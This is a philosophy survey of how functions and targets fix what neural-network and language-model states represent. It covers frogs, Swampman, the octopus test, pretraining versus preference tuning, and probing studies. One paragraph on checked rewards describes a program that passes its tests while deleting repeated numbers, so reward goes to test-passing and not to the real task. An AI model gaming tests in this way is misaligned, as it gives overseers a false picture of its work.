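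### Functions from selection and learning

A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. Pumping, unlike the noise, helped the ancestors of today's animals survive and reproduce. That is why animals still have hearts, so the function of a heart is to pump. A diseased heart that can't pump still has this function, because the function depends on what earlier hearts did. Millikan assigns functions to representations in the same way. Her reliance on evolutionary history sets her theory apart from most other accounts of content, as Polo Camacho and Symons note in *Millikan’s biological explanation of mental representation* (2021).

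Training gives a network a history similar to an organism's evolutionary history. The algorithm repeatedly adjusts each weight to reduce the loss, so a component has its present weights partly because of what it contributed to earlier predictions. Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) allows for functions that come from this kind of history. His task functions are outcomes that a system produces reliably in a range of circumstances and that a process such as natural selection or learning from feedback has stabilised. On this theory, roughly, a part of the system represents the condition that explains how the system achieved those outcomes.

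If this is right, researchers who want to know a component's target should examine versions of the network saved during training. Suppose a component came to distinguish singular from plural subjects because doing so reduced the loss. It would then be a good candidate for having the function of representing grammatical number. If its output also matches something that never affected the loss, that match is more like a side effect, such as the noise a heart makes as it pumps blood.

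### Fly, food or dark speck

Frogs are the standard test of how precisely history can fix a function. A frog snaps at small dark things that move across its field of view, nearly all of which are flies. The state of its visual system that triggers the snap might represent flies, food, or small dark moving things, since the frog's ancestors survived by snapping at things that were all three.

Millikan considers what the rest of the frog needed. Snapping helped frogs survive when the thing they caught was nourishing, whatever its colour, so for Millikan the state represents food. Karen Neander looks instead at the mechanism that produces the state. Selection favoured a visual system that responds to small, dark, moving things, and biologists explain how frogs and toads detect prey by the visible features that trigger certain cells. For Neander, the state represents a thing with those features.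 If a frog snaps at a lead pellet, Millikan would say that its visual system misrepresented the pellet, while Neander would say that the system did what it was supposed to do and the frog was unlucky that the pellet wasn't food.

In his chapter *Use and Error*, Cummins uses an objection of Fodor's against theories of this kind. If two properties go together in an organism's environment, even by coincidence, selection will work equally well whichever of them the organism represents. A defender can reply with a distinction from Elliott Sober. If only the smallest balls in a toy fit through its holes, and all of these happen to be green, then green balls reach the bottom, but they do so because they are small. Similarly, frogs survived because flies are food, not because flies are dark. This is a good answer to Fodor, but it doesn't decide between Millikan and Neander, because the darkness of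 flies explains something too, namely why the frog's visual system responded to them.

Suppose a researcher trains a network to output 1 for pictures of flies and 0 for other pictures. In her training set, every fly is a dark speck and every dark speck is a fly. If she had labelled the pictures by whether they contained a dark speck, every label would have been the same. With the same starting weights and order of pictures, the loss and every change to the weights would have been the same too. So a complete numerical record of the training can't show that the task was to detect flies. We can tell that it was because she looked at each picture and wrote 1 if she saw a fly. The history therefore has to include where the labels came from, and this already involves people.

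Cummins adds that correct representations aren't always the useful ones. Light bends as it passes from air into water, so a trout sees an insect just above the surface in the wrong place. If the trout's jumping routine already compensates for this, a visual system that gave the insect's real position would make the trout miss. Like the field mouse that takes crows for hawks, a trout may also do well by treating all small dark particles as insects, if enough of them are insects and few are harmful.

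Millikan can answer the first case with a projection rule. If the jumping routine uses each apparent position as a sign of the corresponding real position, then a state that records the apparent position represents the real one correctly. The particles are more difficult because the policy that helped the trout's ancestors was to snap at everything, mistakes included. But that policy would have died out without the insects, and it would have worked even better if there had been no other particles. This is a reason to treat the insects as the target and the other particles as a tolerable source of error.

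### Swampman and the untrained twin

In 1987, Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a dead tree in a swamp while he stood nearby. The lightning destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him, called Swampman. Swampman goes home, recognises Davidson's friends and appears to write philosophy. But he has no history of evolution or learning. If functions depend on such a history, his heart doesn't have the function of pumping blood, and at first his thoughts aren't about anything.

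The same thing could happen to a network. A tiny network with four weights of 8 bits each has 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible settings, so a computer choosing weights at random could, with great luck, produce the same weights as a trained network. The two networks would give the same output for every input and the same result under every probe and intervention. Yet on the historical view, only the trained network's states have functions, so only they can misrepresent anything. The untrained twin has to come from a single draw that nobody chose for its results. If an engineer drew random weights until the network worked, this would be a form of selection and would give the network a history.

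Cummins's argument about the rat's map also applies to the twin. If the match between the trained network's states and the world explains why it succeeds, the same match explains why the twin succeeds, and history seems to add nothing to the explanation. Cummins can use this argument to show that the twin's states have content. But he bases targets on functions, and if these functions come from history, the twin's states have contents but no targets. They match many things but aren't supposed to match any of them, so the twin cannot make an error. This conclusion is less surprising than the claim that its states have no content at all.

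Millikan accepts that Swampman's thoughts would at first have no content. Her theory is about what representations actually are, not what people would say about imaginary cases, so she thinks Swampman no more refutes it than a liquid that merely looked like water would refute the chemistry of water. History also explains why the trained network's states match anything, whereas the twin's match by chance. On Shea's account, the difference between the networks may not last long, because the twin starts to acquire task functions of its own if someone puts it to work and feedback helps to keep its behaviour in place.

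Engineers sometimes create an intermediate case by leaving a network's early layers at their random starting weights and training only the later layers. Training then has no effect on what the early layers produce, but it adapts the later layers to use it. If the early layers' output has a target, the target must come from the layers that use that output.

### What the consumer needs

In Millikan's theory, what a representation should match always depends on how its consumer is supposed to use it, which may differ from how the consumer actually uses it. A representation may also have a different content when another part of the system uses it for another purpose. This suits transformers, where many later components can read the same list of activations.

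A single activation can therefore have two targets. In a building's control network, one unit's activation might rise with the temperature at a sensor. The heating controller uses it as a measure of room temperature, and the fire alarm uses it as a sign of fire. On an extremely hot day, the activation may give the heating controller the right temperature but also set off a false alarm.

An activation's content can differ from its target, even though the consumer seems to determine both. The consumer reads activations the same way on every occasion, and this way of reading determines what an activation depicts. What the activation should match depends on what the consumer needs on a particular occasion. For example, the heating controller always treats an activation of 18 as a temperature of 18 degrees. If the room is at 15 degrees this morning, an activation of 18 is an error.

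The consumer account fails if it defines the target as whatever would make the consumer succeed on that occasion. Suppose the controller compares the reading with a desired temperature of 20 degrees and orders enough heat to make up the difference, but a faulty heater delivers only half of it. The room is at 18 degrees. If the activation is 18, the controller orders 2 degrees of warming and the room reaches only 19. If the activation were 16, the controller would order 4 degrees and the room would reach 20. The target would therefore be 16, and an accurate reading of 18 would count as an error. This is Cummins's objection to defining targets by success.

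Millikan avoids the problem by considering what the consumer needs when everything works as it did in the cases that explain why the consumer exists. When the heater works, the controller needs the true temperature. But this makes the consumer's job depend on its history, so the consumers in the untrained twin have no jobs either.

Cummins himself gave another account of functions in a 1975 article, and it doesn't require a history. It treats a part's function as its contribution to some capacity of the larger system. The twin's parts have such functions because they contribute to its capacity to predict. But the noise a heart makes also contributes to a capacity, the body's capacity to be diagnosed by a doctor. On this account, then, a part has a function only relative to a capacity that someone has chosen to explain, and the twin's weights don't determine which capacity to choose.

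### Designers, users and interpreters

People routinely determine the targets of maps and scale models. Philosophers of science call something an "epistemic representation" if people can use it to learn about something else. Naval engineers pull a model hull through a tank to estimate how much resistance a ship will meet. The ship is the target because the engineers are using the model to learn about it, and they could later use the same model for a different ship of the same shape. Similarly, one linguist might use a language model to study how adults choose between two verbs, while another uses it as a rough model of how children learn them. The same weights would then have different targets. The untrained twin causes no difficulty for this view, because people can use it in all the same ways.

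It is harder to see how users could assign targets to the parts of a network. When Othello-GPT made its first predictions, nobody knew about the directions for "mine" and "yours". If only users can assign targets, the activations along these directions had no targets until researchers found the directions, and so could not have been wrong before then. A defender could reasonably reply that the parts inherit their targets from the whole. If people use the network to predict legal moves, and one part helps by tracking a disc's colour, then that part is supposed to get the colour right. But this reply depends on what the part contributes, which isn't up to the users.

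Lucie has a similar question about SmartCredit's final output, as well as about the unit in the middle. She wants to know why the output of 550 is an assessment of her creditworthiness. Cappelen and Dever are externalists, who think content depends on facts outside the system, such as its causal history. In Saul Kripke's externalist theory of names, someone gives a person a name, and others pick it up from earlier speakers, intending to refer to the same person. A network has no such intentions. Cappelen and Dever argue that existing externalist theories are too closely tied to human beings, and that philosophers should look for more general versions that also apply to AI systems.

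SmartCredit's training suggests how such a version might work. Its developers used millions of old cases, each with a score from a human credit assessor, and adjusted the network until its outputs came close to those scores. The same initial network could have learned to assess political affiliation from different data. The causal connection with the assessors' judgements is therefore a plausible reason why 550 means what it does, and Lucie can't change that meaning by deciding to read the number as something else. Interpreters still have a role, because Cappelen and Dever suggest choosing between theories of content partly by how much knowledge interpreters would gain. The connection with human judgements is much less direct for the unit whose output was 13,483, because the training data contained no human score for that unit.

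Frances Egan has a more deflationary view. In *How to Think about Mental Content*, she says what it takes for a physical device to add.

For a device to add, there must be a mapping f from its physical states to numbers such that if states p and q together lead to state r, then f(p) + f(q) = f(r). Egan treats this mathematical description as part of the scientific theory itself. She treats the further claim that a state represents flies, edges or temperatures as an explanatory gloss, which a theorist adds to show how the mathematics helps explain an ability of interest. On this view, someone who studies the frog's diet can say that its state represents food, someone who studies its eyesight can say that the same state represents small dark moving things, and neither has to be wrong.

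A gloss makes error depend on the theorist's interests as well. *Use and Error* describes a calculator that receives 19, 18 and 25. The units add to 22, so the calculator correctly writes 2, but it then carries 10 instead of 20 and puts a 5 in the next place. We can call it an adder that has misrepresented the carry, or a "shmadder" that has worked perfectly. Cummins admits there is little reason to prefer one description over the other.

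In other cases he thinks there is a real difference. Someone with distorted memories of her parents may plan a wedding badly even though her ability to plan is sound. Placing the fault in her memories explains why her plans succeed when they don't involve her family. Similarly, if a network fails at every task that uses a certain state and does well at the others, the fault probably lies in that state. Egan could accept this as a reason to prefer one gloss to another without adding a fact about what the state is supposed to match.

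Knoll (2015), in *The Explanatory Role of Intentional Content in Cognitive Science*, takes a middle position. Knoll thinks some talk of representation in cognitive science is no more literal than saying that water seeks its own level, and that computation without content can explain many self-contained processes, including early perception. Content does help to explain processes that are open to revision in the light of any other information the system has. Even if content doesn't help to explain one process, the states involved may still have content, because they may also take part in another process that it does help to explain.

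Nobody could discover from a network's weights alone whether its states are about something, because the untrained twin has the same weights. It can still be a fact about the network, since many facts about a thing depend on its relations to other things. A genuine banknote may differ from a perfect forgery only in where it came from, but only the genuine one is money. If history fixes a network's targets, they are equally factual, and nobody's later opinion can change them. If users fix the targets, they change when the users' purposes do, and it would be clearer to say that people use the network to represent something.

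### One unit with three targets

A railway company trains a small network to open a train's doors at the right stations. One unit receives n, the number of turns a wheel has made since the train left station A. In training, markers beside the track supply the true distance from A in kilometres, and the loss measures the gap between this distance and the unit's activation, u. A turn of the wheel moves the train 2.5 metres, so 400 turns take it one kilometre, and the training algorithm arrives at:

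u = n / 400

Later, the company replaces the door system but keeps the unit and connects it to an oil pump, which releases a drop whenever u rises by 1. The wheel bearings need a drop every 400 turns. The staff also notice that the train usually travels one kilometre a minute, so they display u on a screen as minutes since departure.

On an icy day, the wheel turns 4,800 times, but it slips without moving the train on 1,200 of those turns. The train has travelled 9 kilometres in 15 minutes, and u is 12.

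| What fixes the target | Target | Correct value | u = 12 is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training history | Distance from A in kilometres | 9 | too high |
| What the pump needs | Wheel turns, in units of 400 | 12 | correct |
| How the staff use it | Minutes since departure | 15 | too low |

These answers are open to dispute. A follower of Neander might say that even in training, the unit's function was to respond to wheel turns, just as the function of the frog's visual system is to respond to small dark things. One could also say that the unit has all three targets, each relative to a different purpose. This is consistent, but "the unit is in error" would then be incomplete unless we specify a purpose, just as "the station is on the left" is incomplete unless we specify a viewpoint.

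When the rails are dry and the train runs at its usual speed, all three targets have the same value, so no measurement of the unit can distinguish them. The icy day shows that u follows the turns of the wheel rather than the distance or the time. Whether this is a fault depends on what u is supposed to follow. To find that out, an engineer would have to look outside the unit, at the training records, the pump or the screen.

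## Is a language model's target text or the world?

A language model's training data is almost entirely text, and pretraining adjusts the model's weights only to improve its predictions of the next token. Some philosophers and linguists conclude that if the model's internal states are about anything, they are about text.

### The octopus and the recordings

In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated this idea with an octopus. Two English speakers live on neighbouring desert islands and exchange telegraph messages through an underwater cable. An extremely intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen a coconut, but it learns which signals tend to follow which. Then it cuts the cable and answers the messages itself. Its replies may be fluent, but they seem to mean something only to the islanders who read them.

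Bender and Koller expected the islanders to discover the octopus eventually, for instance by asking it how to build a coconut catapult. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) point out that language models often answer such questions plausibly, so they consider a harder case in which the islanders never notice the change. Stevan Harnad raised the grounding problem in 1990 for programs that manipulate symbols, and Coelho Mollo and Millière apply it to a network's vectors. Harnad compared these programs to someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese, where every definition leads to more unfamiliar characters.

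Coelho Mollo and Millière use a second thought experiment to argue that, contrary to what the octopus story suggests, the trouble isn't a lack of sense organs. In it, a brain implant called the sensorigraph records everything a person perceives and every movement she makes. Engineers fit millions of people with one at birth and train a network to predict how the recordings continue. The network's data include the sight of coconuts, the sound of them falling and the hand movements of people opening them. But the training algorithm only compares predictions with recordings, and the network never opens a coconut. If the octopus's states are about signals because it learned only to predict signals, then this network's states are about recordings for the same reason.

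The strength of the sceptical case therefore comes from what the training algorithm scores, and adding pictures to the data does not answer it. The argument has three premises:

1. A state represents something only if it has the function of carrying information about it.
2. The states of a trained network get their functions from what training selected them for.
3. Pretraining scores only how well the model predicts the next token.

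According to the argument from training, a pretrained model's states represent text because their functions concern text. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) similarly argues that if language models have any implicit beliefs, these are about statistical correlations between tokens. Thomas Hofweber and his co-authors make the related point that the standard of correctness for a pretrained model is fit to the data. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* rejects the argument from training, along with other sceptical challenges.

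The usual formula for the loss shows why the argument is attractive:

loss = −log p(next token)

Suppose a document continues "The capital of Poland is" with "Warsaw". If the model gave "Warsaw" a probability of 0.8, the loss is 0.22, using natural logarithms. If it gave 0.5, the loss is 0.69. Suppose instead that the writer mistakenly put "Kraków", to which the model gave a probability of 0.01. The loss is then 4.61, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make "Kraków" more likely next time, because the loss is calculated from the model's probability for the word in the document and not from any fact about Poland.

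### Where else could content come from?

Cummins would reject the premise that content requires a function, but he could accept the rest as an argument about targets. A model's states could then represent Europe inaccurately without being in error, because they were supposed to match only text.

Another way to reject the premise is to say that a state gets its meaning from its relations to other states in the same system. Piantadosi and Hill defend such a view for language models, using conceptual role semantics. On this theory, a state means "bachelor" partly because it leads to the state that means "unmarried". *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that the theory may not apply, because it was meant for thinkers whose inferences also involve non-linguistic representations of the things around them.

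Coelho Mollo and Millière have a more general objection. A set of states can fit together in indefinitely many ways, and something has to explain why one of them is about our world. The June 2025 version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* makes an exception for logical words such as "and", whose meaning may consist entirely in the inferences they allow. But relations between states cannot by themselves explain how a state comes to be about Warsaw, for the reason that made Newman's objection so damaging to theories based on structure alone.

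Training may not be the only source of functions, either. A user can give a model several colour names with their numerical codes, then ask for the code of another colour. The model often learns the task from the examples, although its weights do not change. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that the states involved acquire a temporary function, because the right answer depends on the colour and some research finds that processing the examples works like a short round of learning. However, this learning fits the model's processing to the examples in the prompt, even if the user supplies the wrong codes. The colours themselves affect the processing only through the user who chose the examples, so this kind of learning gives the sceptic little reason to change her mind.

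### What the loss scores and what it selects for

Pretraining scores a language model only on how well it predicts text, but that doesn't by itself show that the model's states are only about text. Natural selection likewise scores only how many descendants an organism leaves. If a state could be about only what selection scores, a frog's visual states would be about descendants. On teleosemantic theories, they are about flies, food or dark specks, because responding to such things is how the states helped frogs leave descendants. Similarly, a state in a language model might have helped reduce the loss by carrying information about something other than text.

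Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish a model's proximate function, predicting the next token, from its ultimate functions, which are what it is supposed to achieve by doing so. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), the published version, sets two conditions for a state to be about something in the world. The state must carry information about that thing through some causal connection, and a history of selection must have given the state the function of carrying this information.

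The causal connection is the easier condition to meet, since people wrote the training text and the world influenced what they wrote. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) objects that a model learns patterns in human language about the world, not patterns in the world itself. But patterns in language can carry information about patterns in the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière's example is "Veni, vidi, vici", where the order of the words matches the order of the events. They also note that most people who talk about enriched uranium have never been near any. Those people learned about it from others, and their words are still about uranium. A model trained only on text, though, has none of the direct contact that people have with many other things.

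Coelho Mollo and Millière argue from efficiency that pretraining can also provide the right functions. There are far more ways to describe the world than there are states of the world. Suppose there are 50 countries and 200 ways to ask for a capital. A model that memorised an answer to every question would need 10,000 entries. A model that stored the capitals separately from the phrasings would need only 250, one for each country and one for each phrasing. Since a network has a limited number of weights, training should favour the second arrangement. More generally, minimising the loss on the next token is mathematically equivalent to compressing the text as much as possible. They argue that when a structured part of the world produced the text, the most efficient compression follows the structure of the text's causes.

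This makes it plausible that the model has a separate state for Poland's capital, used in answering every version of the question. It doesn't show that the state is about the capital, because the 50 entries would be just as efficient if each stood for the city name that writers use in a certain kind of sentence. *Statistical Structure Failure of Pointing* raises the further problem that compression preserves recurring patterns but not necessarily what a particular statement referred to. For example, a model could compress thousands of news reports about mayors opening bridges by learning that mayors open bridges, and lose the information about which mayor and which bridge each report concerned. This is less of a problem for Warsaw, because so many documents mention it.

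The deeper difficulty for the argument from pretraining is a version of the distance problem. Whether Warsaw is the capital of Poland affects what people write, and what they write affects the loss. The model's state carries information about both the city and the writing. A theorist can say the frog's state is about the fly rather than the image on its retina because the fly fed the frog. In pretraining, the token corresponds to the fly, because once the text is fixed, facts about Poland make no further difference to the loss.

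A defender could reply that we often explain successful predictions by their hidden causes. A network trained to predict a patient's symptoms tomorrow from her symptoms today might have a state that tracks whether she has an infection. This would improve its predictions because the infection causes the symptoms on both days. It seems natural to say that the state represents the infection, although the loss depended only on symptoms. A language model's state might represent Poland's capital for the same reason. This is a good reply as long as the hidden cause and its effects occur together. To decide which of them the state represents, we need a case where one occurs without the other.

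### When Poland moves its capital

In an example from Williams, Poland moves its capital, but for a while most text still names Warsaw as the capital. A model that answers "Warsaw" succeeds if its task is to predict tokens but fails if its task is to answer questions, even though its weights, activations and output are the same in both cases.

Suppose that Poland has moved its capital to Kraków, but 90% of new documents still complete "The capital of Poland is" with "Warsaw" and only 10% with "Kraków". A next-token predictor minimizes its average loss on these completions, at 0.33, by giving "Warsaw" a probability of 0.9 and "Kraków" 0.1. A model that reversed these probabilities would be much better informed about Poland, but its average loss would be 2.08. Continued pretraining on these documents would therefore make the better-informed model out of date.

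This is also evidence about the original training, when Warsaw really was the capital. A state that matched the text and a state that matched the world would have done equally well then, just as the balls that fell through Sober's toy were both small and green. We can find out which property mattered by asking what would have happened to something that had only one of them. A small red ball would have fallen through the toy, but a large green one would not. Likewise, a state that matched only the text would have survived pretraining, while one that matched only the world would not.

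Some text is more reliable than other text, so a model can reduce its loss by predicting that an encyclopedia will be right and that a careless student will repeat a common mistake. It might do this with one state that tracks the facts and another that tracks how well informed the writer is. The first state looks like a much better candidate for being about the world, but its function is at most to track what well-informed writers say, because if every reliable encyclopedia had the same outdated entry, the training algorithm would adjust the state to fit that entry.

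Coelho Mollo and Millière think pretraining gives states functions concerning the world in limited domains, but they do not claim that it usually does. Their main example is Othello-GPT. In Othello, the rules guarantee that a complete list of moves determines the position, so the text cannot be out of date about the board, as it can be about Poland. This makes games the most favourable case for their argument. It also means that no legal game can distinguish a state that matches the board from one that matches what the list of moves implies about the board.

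For facts like Poland's capital, then, the sceptic has the stronger argument about pretraining. But "about text" can mean several things. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), concludes that the activations of pretrained models represent co-occurrence statistics, which record how often words or other items appear together. This seems too narrow if it means a summary of combinations that occurred in training. Othello-GPT predicted legal moves after sequences it had never received, so whatever its states represent must extend to new sequences. In a Brains Blog post written after their paper appeared, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that what a model represents may not match human concepts at all. A state that tracks what well-informed writers say about capitals would be a mild example, since it is about neither the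 Polish constitution nor word counts.

### Fine-tuning on human preferences

Williams thinks the conclusion about the Warsaw case is different for a chatbot. Developers fine-tune chatbots partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). First, the model produces several answers to a prompt, and human raters rank them by criteria such as honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness. Next, the developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict the rankings. Finally, they adjust the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly, without changing its original behaviour too much.

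In pretraining, the loss penalises a false sentence only if it was unlikely to appear in the text. In RLHF, raters can mark an answer down because of what it means, so they can penalise a false sentence however common it is. Williams concludes that a purely pretrained model has the task of predicting the next token, while a fine-tuned model can have the task of giving appropriate answers, including true ones.

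*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* holds that models learn to predict tokens throughout training. It describes fine-tuning as more token prediction on specialised data, sometimes with human feedback to determine the correct completion. This description fits instruction tuning, in which developers train the model to reproduce sample answers. It fits preference tuning much less well because, although the model still outputs tokens, the training signal is based on comparisons of whole answers and may favour one that no document contains.

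Coelho Mollo and Millière illustrate preference tuning with a simpler method called direct preference optimisation, which does without a reward model. Judges choose the more accurate of two answers, and the algorithm makes that answer more probable relative to the other one. The loss for one pair of answers is:

loss = −log σ(β(m₁ − m₂))

Here m₁ is the logarithm of the ratio of the preferred answer's current probability to its probability before tuning, m₂ is the same quantity for the rejected answer, σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly changes from the original model affect the loss. Suppose the judges prefer "Kraków" to "Warsaw" and β is 1. Before tuning, m₁ and m₂ are both 0, so the loss is 0.69. If tuning raises the probability of "Kraków" from 0.1 to 0.2 and lowers that of "Warsaw" from 0.9 to 0.8, the loss falls to 0.37.

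The change favours states that help the model give true answers. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that these states therefore acquire the function of carrying information about the world, and that they misrepresent it when they lead to false answers. The model need not be very accurate for its states to have this function, just as the field mouse can represent hawks even though it often mistakes crows for them.

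Grindrod (2024) objects that fine-tuning is too marginal to determine whether a system's states are about anything, because pretraining gives language models most of their abilities and models were already impressive without human feedback. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that this confuses ability with content, since even a simple organism can have states that are about its surroundings, and a complex system can do impressive things without them.

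Coelho Mollo and Millière are right about this, but Grindrod's objection does highlight that preference tuning may affect only a small part of a model. Their claim that tuning gives a model's states new functions covers only subjects where the raters paid attention to accuracy. If no rater checked an answer about Estonian tax law, the model's states for that subject have only the functions that pretraining gave them, if any. A chatbot could then have some states that are supposed to match the world and others that are supposed to match text, and its activations would not show which are which.

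*The Vector Grounding Problem* accepts the even stranger consequence that states in two models with identical weights can have different functions. Suppose one model is pretrained and then preference-tuned, while another is only pretrained and by coincidence ends up with the same weights. Every state that got its function from preference tuning in the first model lacks that function in the second. If Poland's capital moves and both models still give it as "Warsaw", the first may have misrepresented Poland while the second has made no mistake. For someone who accepts that functions depend on history, this is no worse than the case of the untrained twin.

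### Do the raters supply the connection to the world?

In preference tuning, the world affects the loss only through the judges' choice. They prefer "Kraków" if they believe Kraków is the capital. During the first week after the move, most of them might still believe it is Warsaw. The algorithm would then make "Warsaw" more probable, as pretraining does.

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* concludes that fine-tuning redirects a model's representations towards human beliefs, as expressed in text and in annotations of the model's outputs. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, makes a similar objection to Coelho Mollo and Millière. On this view, a language model's selection history is connected to the world only through the human raters, so the model's states are only supposed to match the raters' beliefs about Poland.

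A connection that passes through other people isn't a problem in itself. Coelho Mollo and Millière make this point about uranium, and it also applies to teaching. A child who learns the capital of Poland from her teacher is praised when her answer matches what the teacher believes, but we don't usually say her thought is about the teacher's beliefs. If the teacher is wrong, the child is wrong too, even though she is praised.

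However, the theory needs a reason to treat the model like the child. The child can look at a newspaper, notice that her answer conflicts with it and change her mind. She has learned in many other situations, such as looking for her shoes, that what she was told can be false. These experiences help give her beliefs the function of matching the facts. A model whose only feedback comes from raters has no such history, because its training favours the raters' beliefs whenever they differ from the facts.

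Developers could point out that they told the raters to reward true answers, not popular ones. If this instruction determines what the training is for, then a rater who approves a false answer has made a mistake, and her approval doesn't change the target. This reply is reasonable for people who think designers determine the functions of artefacts. But it makes the target depend on the developers' intention, just as the variable Average in Johnson's program was supposed to hold the average grade only because she intended it to. Coelho Mollo and Millière want meaning that doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation. They can include designers and raters in the causal history, but they can't let the designers' intention alone decide whether the target is the facts or the raters' beliefs.

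One could avoid the difficulty by accepting that people determine the target. Ruyant, in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, treats language models as epistemic representations, like the naval engineers' model hull. He argues that they represent a class of appropriate linguistic production that their makers construct, rather than the structure of natural languages or, directly, the world. People mostly use the models to generate fictitious instances of this class. On this view, "Warsaw" is a failure if the makers consider only a true answer appropriate here. But this gives a target to the model as a whole, and doesn't explain whether a particular state inside it is supposed to match anything.

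*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* also argues that a system can have cognitive abilities relevant to the world, including understanding, without having states directed at the world. A model that reliably matches what well-informed people believe about Poland will be useful to a traveller whether its target is text or the world. The target makes a difference when those people are wrong, because a state that matches their false belief is in error only if its target is the world.

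### Rewards that depend on checked results

Some training signals depend on a result that no person has to judge. Developers can run a program the model wrote, verify its proof with software, or check whether its actions had the intended effect. Training still changes the probabilities of tokens, but the reward depends on what happens when a computer or robot acts on those tokens.

A common programming mistake shows the difference. In Python, scores.sort() sorts a list of scores but doesn't return it. A programmer who doesn't know this may write best = scores.sort(), which sets "best" to None instead of the sorted list. If the mistake is common in the training text, pretraining will make a model more likely to repeat it. A rater who shares the misunderstanding may approve the code. But the code will fail a test that runs it and checks "best", regardless of what anyone wrote or believed.

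The sceptic's premise remains true of pretraining but not of the model's whole training, and the objection about human beliefs doesn't apply in the same way. The model's output leads to reward through the command's effects, just as the frog's snap leads to its next meal through the fly. On a teleosemantic theory, a state that survived training because it carried information about those effects is a good candidate for representing them. Training would have favoured the state if it was accurate, even if the text and the raters' beliefs were both wrong.

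A program can pass its tests without doing the job it was written for. Suppose a model has to write a program that sorts lists, and no list in the tests contains the same number twice. A program that sorts a list but also deletes repeated numbers would pass every test. The training record fits the targets "what sorts the list" and "what passes these tests" equally well, but if the two had favored different programs during training, the reward would have gone to the one that passed. The person who chose the tests can affect the reward because her beliefs about sorting shape their design, but once she has chosen them, she does not decide whether a program passes.

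Proofs are an unusual case for a theory that requires a causal connection, because numbers don't cause anything. A model's state therefore cannot carry information about numbers in the way that smoke carries information about fire. Proof-checking software tests whether each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, but it cannot check whether the formal statement expresses the theorem the mathematician had in mind. Checked proofs may give a model's states the function of tracking which steps the rules allow. Whether this makes the states about numbers, and not only about formal symbols, depends on how the theory treats mathematics in general, including human mathematics.

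Coelho Mollo and Millière, who discuss physical actions in most detail, argue that a body does not by itself change what a model's states are about. In SayCan, a language model breaks an instruction into simple actions for a robot, but the developers did not train the model further on whether those actions succeeded, so its states have the same functions as before. Newer systems, such as RT-2 and OpenVLA, learn to map images and instructions to actions. Coelho Mollo and Millière think this training plausibly selects states for carrying information about the objects the robot handles. In their blog post, they make the same point about Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π-series, whose training combines perception, action and success.

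This conclusion depends on how the developers calculate the loss. If a robot learns by copying recorded movements, the algorithm compares its movements with the recording, so a robot that copied the recording perfectly but dropped the mug would have zero loss. The sceptical argument would then apply to recorded movements just as it applied to sensorigraph recordings. If the robot is instead rewarded when the mug reaches the table, what happens to the mug itself determines the reward.

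*Semiotic Grounding as a Precondition*, an essay on AI alignment, also makes interaction with the world central. It argues that people could cooperate with a language model only if its words reliably referred to the world, which would require the model to track the world by interacting with it. This requirement is stricter than that of Coelho Mollo and Millière, who think that states shaped by human feedback can already be about the world. The essay adds that interacting with the world is itself risky.

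Wojciech Kryszak, a reader of the Brains Blog post, asked what distinguishes these systems from an ordinary industrial controller. Engineers also adjust a controller's settings until it does its job, and decide what counts as success. For a teleosemantic theory, there may be no difference that matters, since the heating controller's reading also had a target and could miss it. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept this comparison without saying that a controller understands heat, because they do not think that having such states amounts to understanding.

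Tool use also makes it harder to say which part of a system has a given target. Many systems now combine a language model with a search tool, an external memory and a program that runs code. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether the content belongs to the model, another part or the whole system, and suggest that different parts may acquire content through different histories. Suppose such a system looks up Poland's capital on a government website and answers "Kraków", while the language model alone would still answer "Warsaw". If training rewarded the system for finding the current answer, the "Kraków" note in its memory may have the function of matching the present capital. The state inside the model that favours "Warsaw" may still have only the function that pretraining gave it.

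## Places, dates and colours in language models

Cities that are near each other also tend to be mentioned in the same sentences. So when a language model's activations for city names match the cities' layout on the globe, the model may be using that layout, or only statistics about how their names occur in text. An experiment has to do more than find this match to distinguish between the two possibilities.

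### A map from Llama-2

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) tried to extract a literal map of the world from a language model. They collected the names and coordinates of 39,585 places, including cities, lakes and buildings. They also made similar lists for the United States and New York City, and three lists of names with dates. They ran each name through the model, recorded the activations at its last token, and trained linear probes to predict the coordinates or the date.

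The researchers used existing language models, the base versions of Llama-2 and the Pythia models, and trained only the probes. Williams says incorrectly that they trained the language models on texts about these places and events. The result is more interesting because nobody had set out to teach the models geography.

They scored each probe on names that it had not been trained on:

R² = 1 − (squared error of the probe) / (squared error of always guessing the average)

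A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that does no better than guessing the average scores 0. These are the scores for the largest model, which has 70 billion weights, at a layer 60% of the way through:

| Names | What the probe predicts | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Places in the world | Latitude and longitude | 0.911 |
| Places in the United States | Latitude and longitude | 0.864 |
| Places in New York City | Latitude and longitude | 0.359 |
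| Historical figures | Year of death | 0.835 |
| Songs, films and books | Release date | 0.885 |
| News headlines | Publication date | 0.746 |

Non-linear probes did hardly any better (0.926 for places in the world), so any information the activations contain about location is in a fairly simple form.

### Countries or coordinates?

Gurnee and Tegmark point out that a probe could get a high score even if the model did not represent coordinates. Suppose the activations have one direction for "in France", another for "in Japan", and so on. A probe could learn from its training examples to convert "in France" into the latitude and longitude of the middle of France. The model would then represent only the country, and the coordinates would come from the probe. The probe would put Lille and Marseille at the same point, but this error is small on the scale of the globe.

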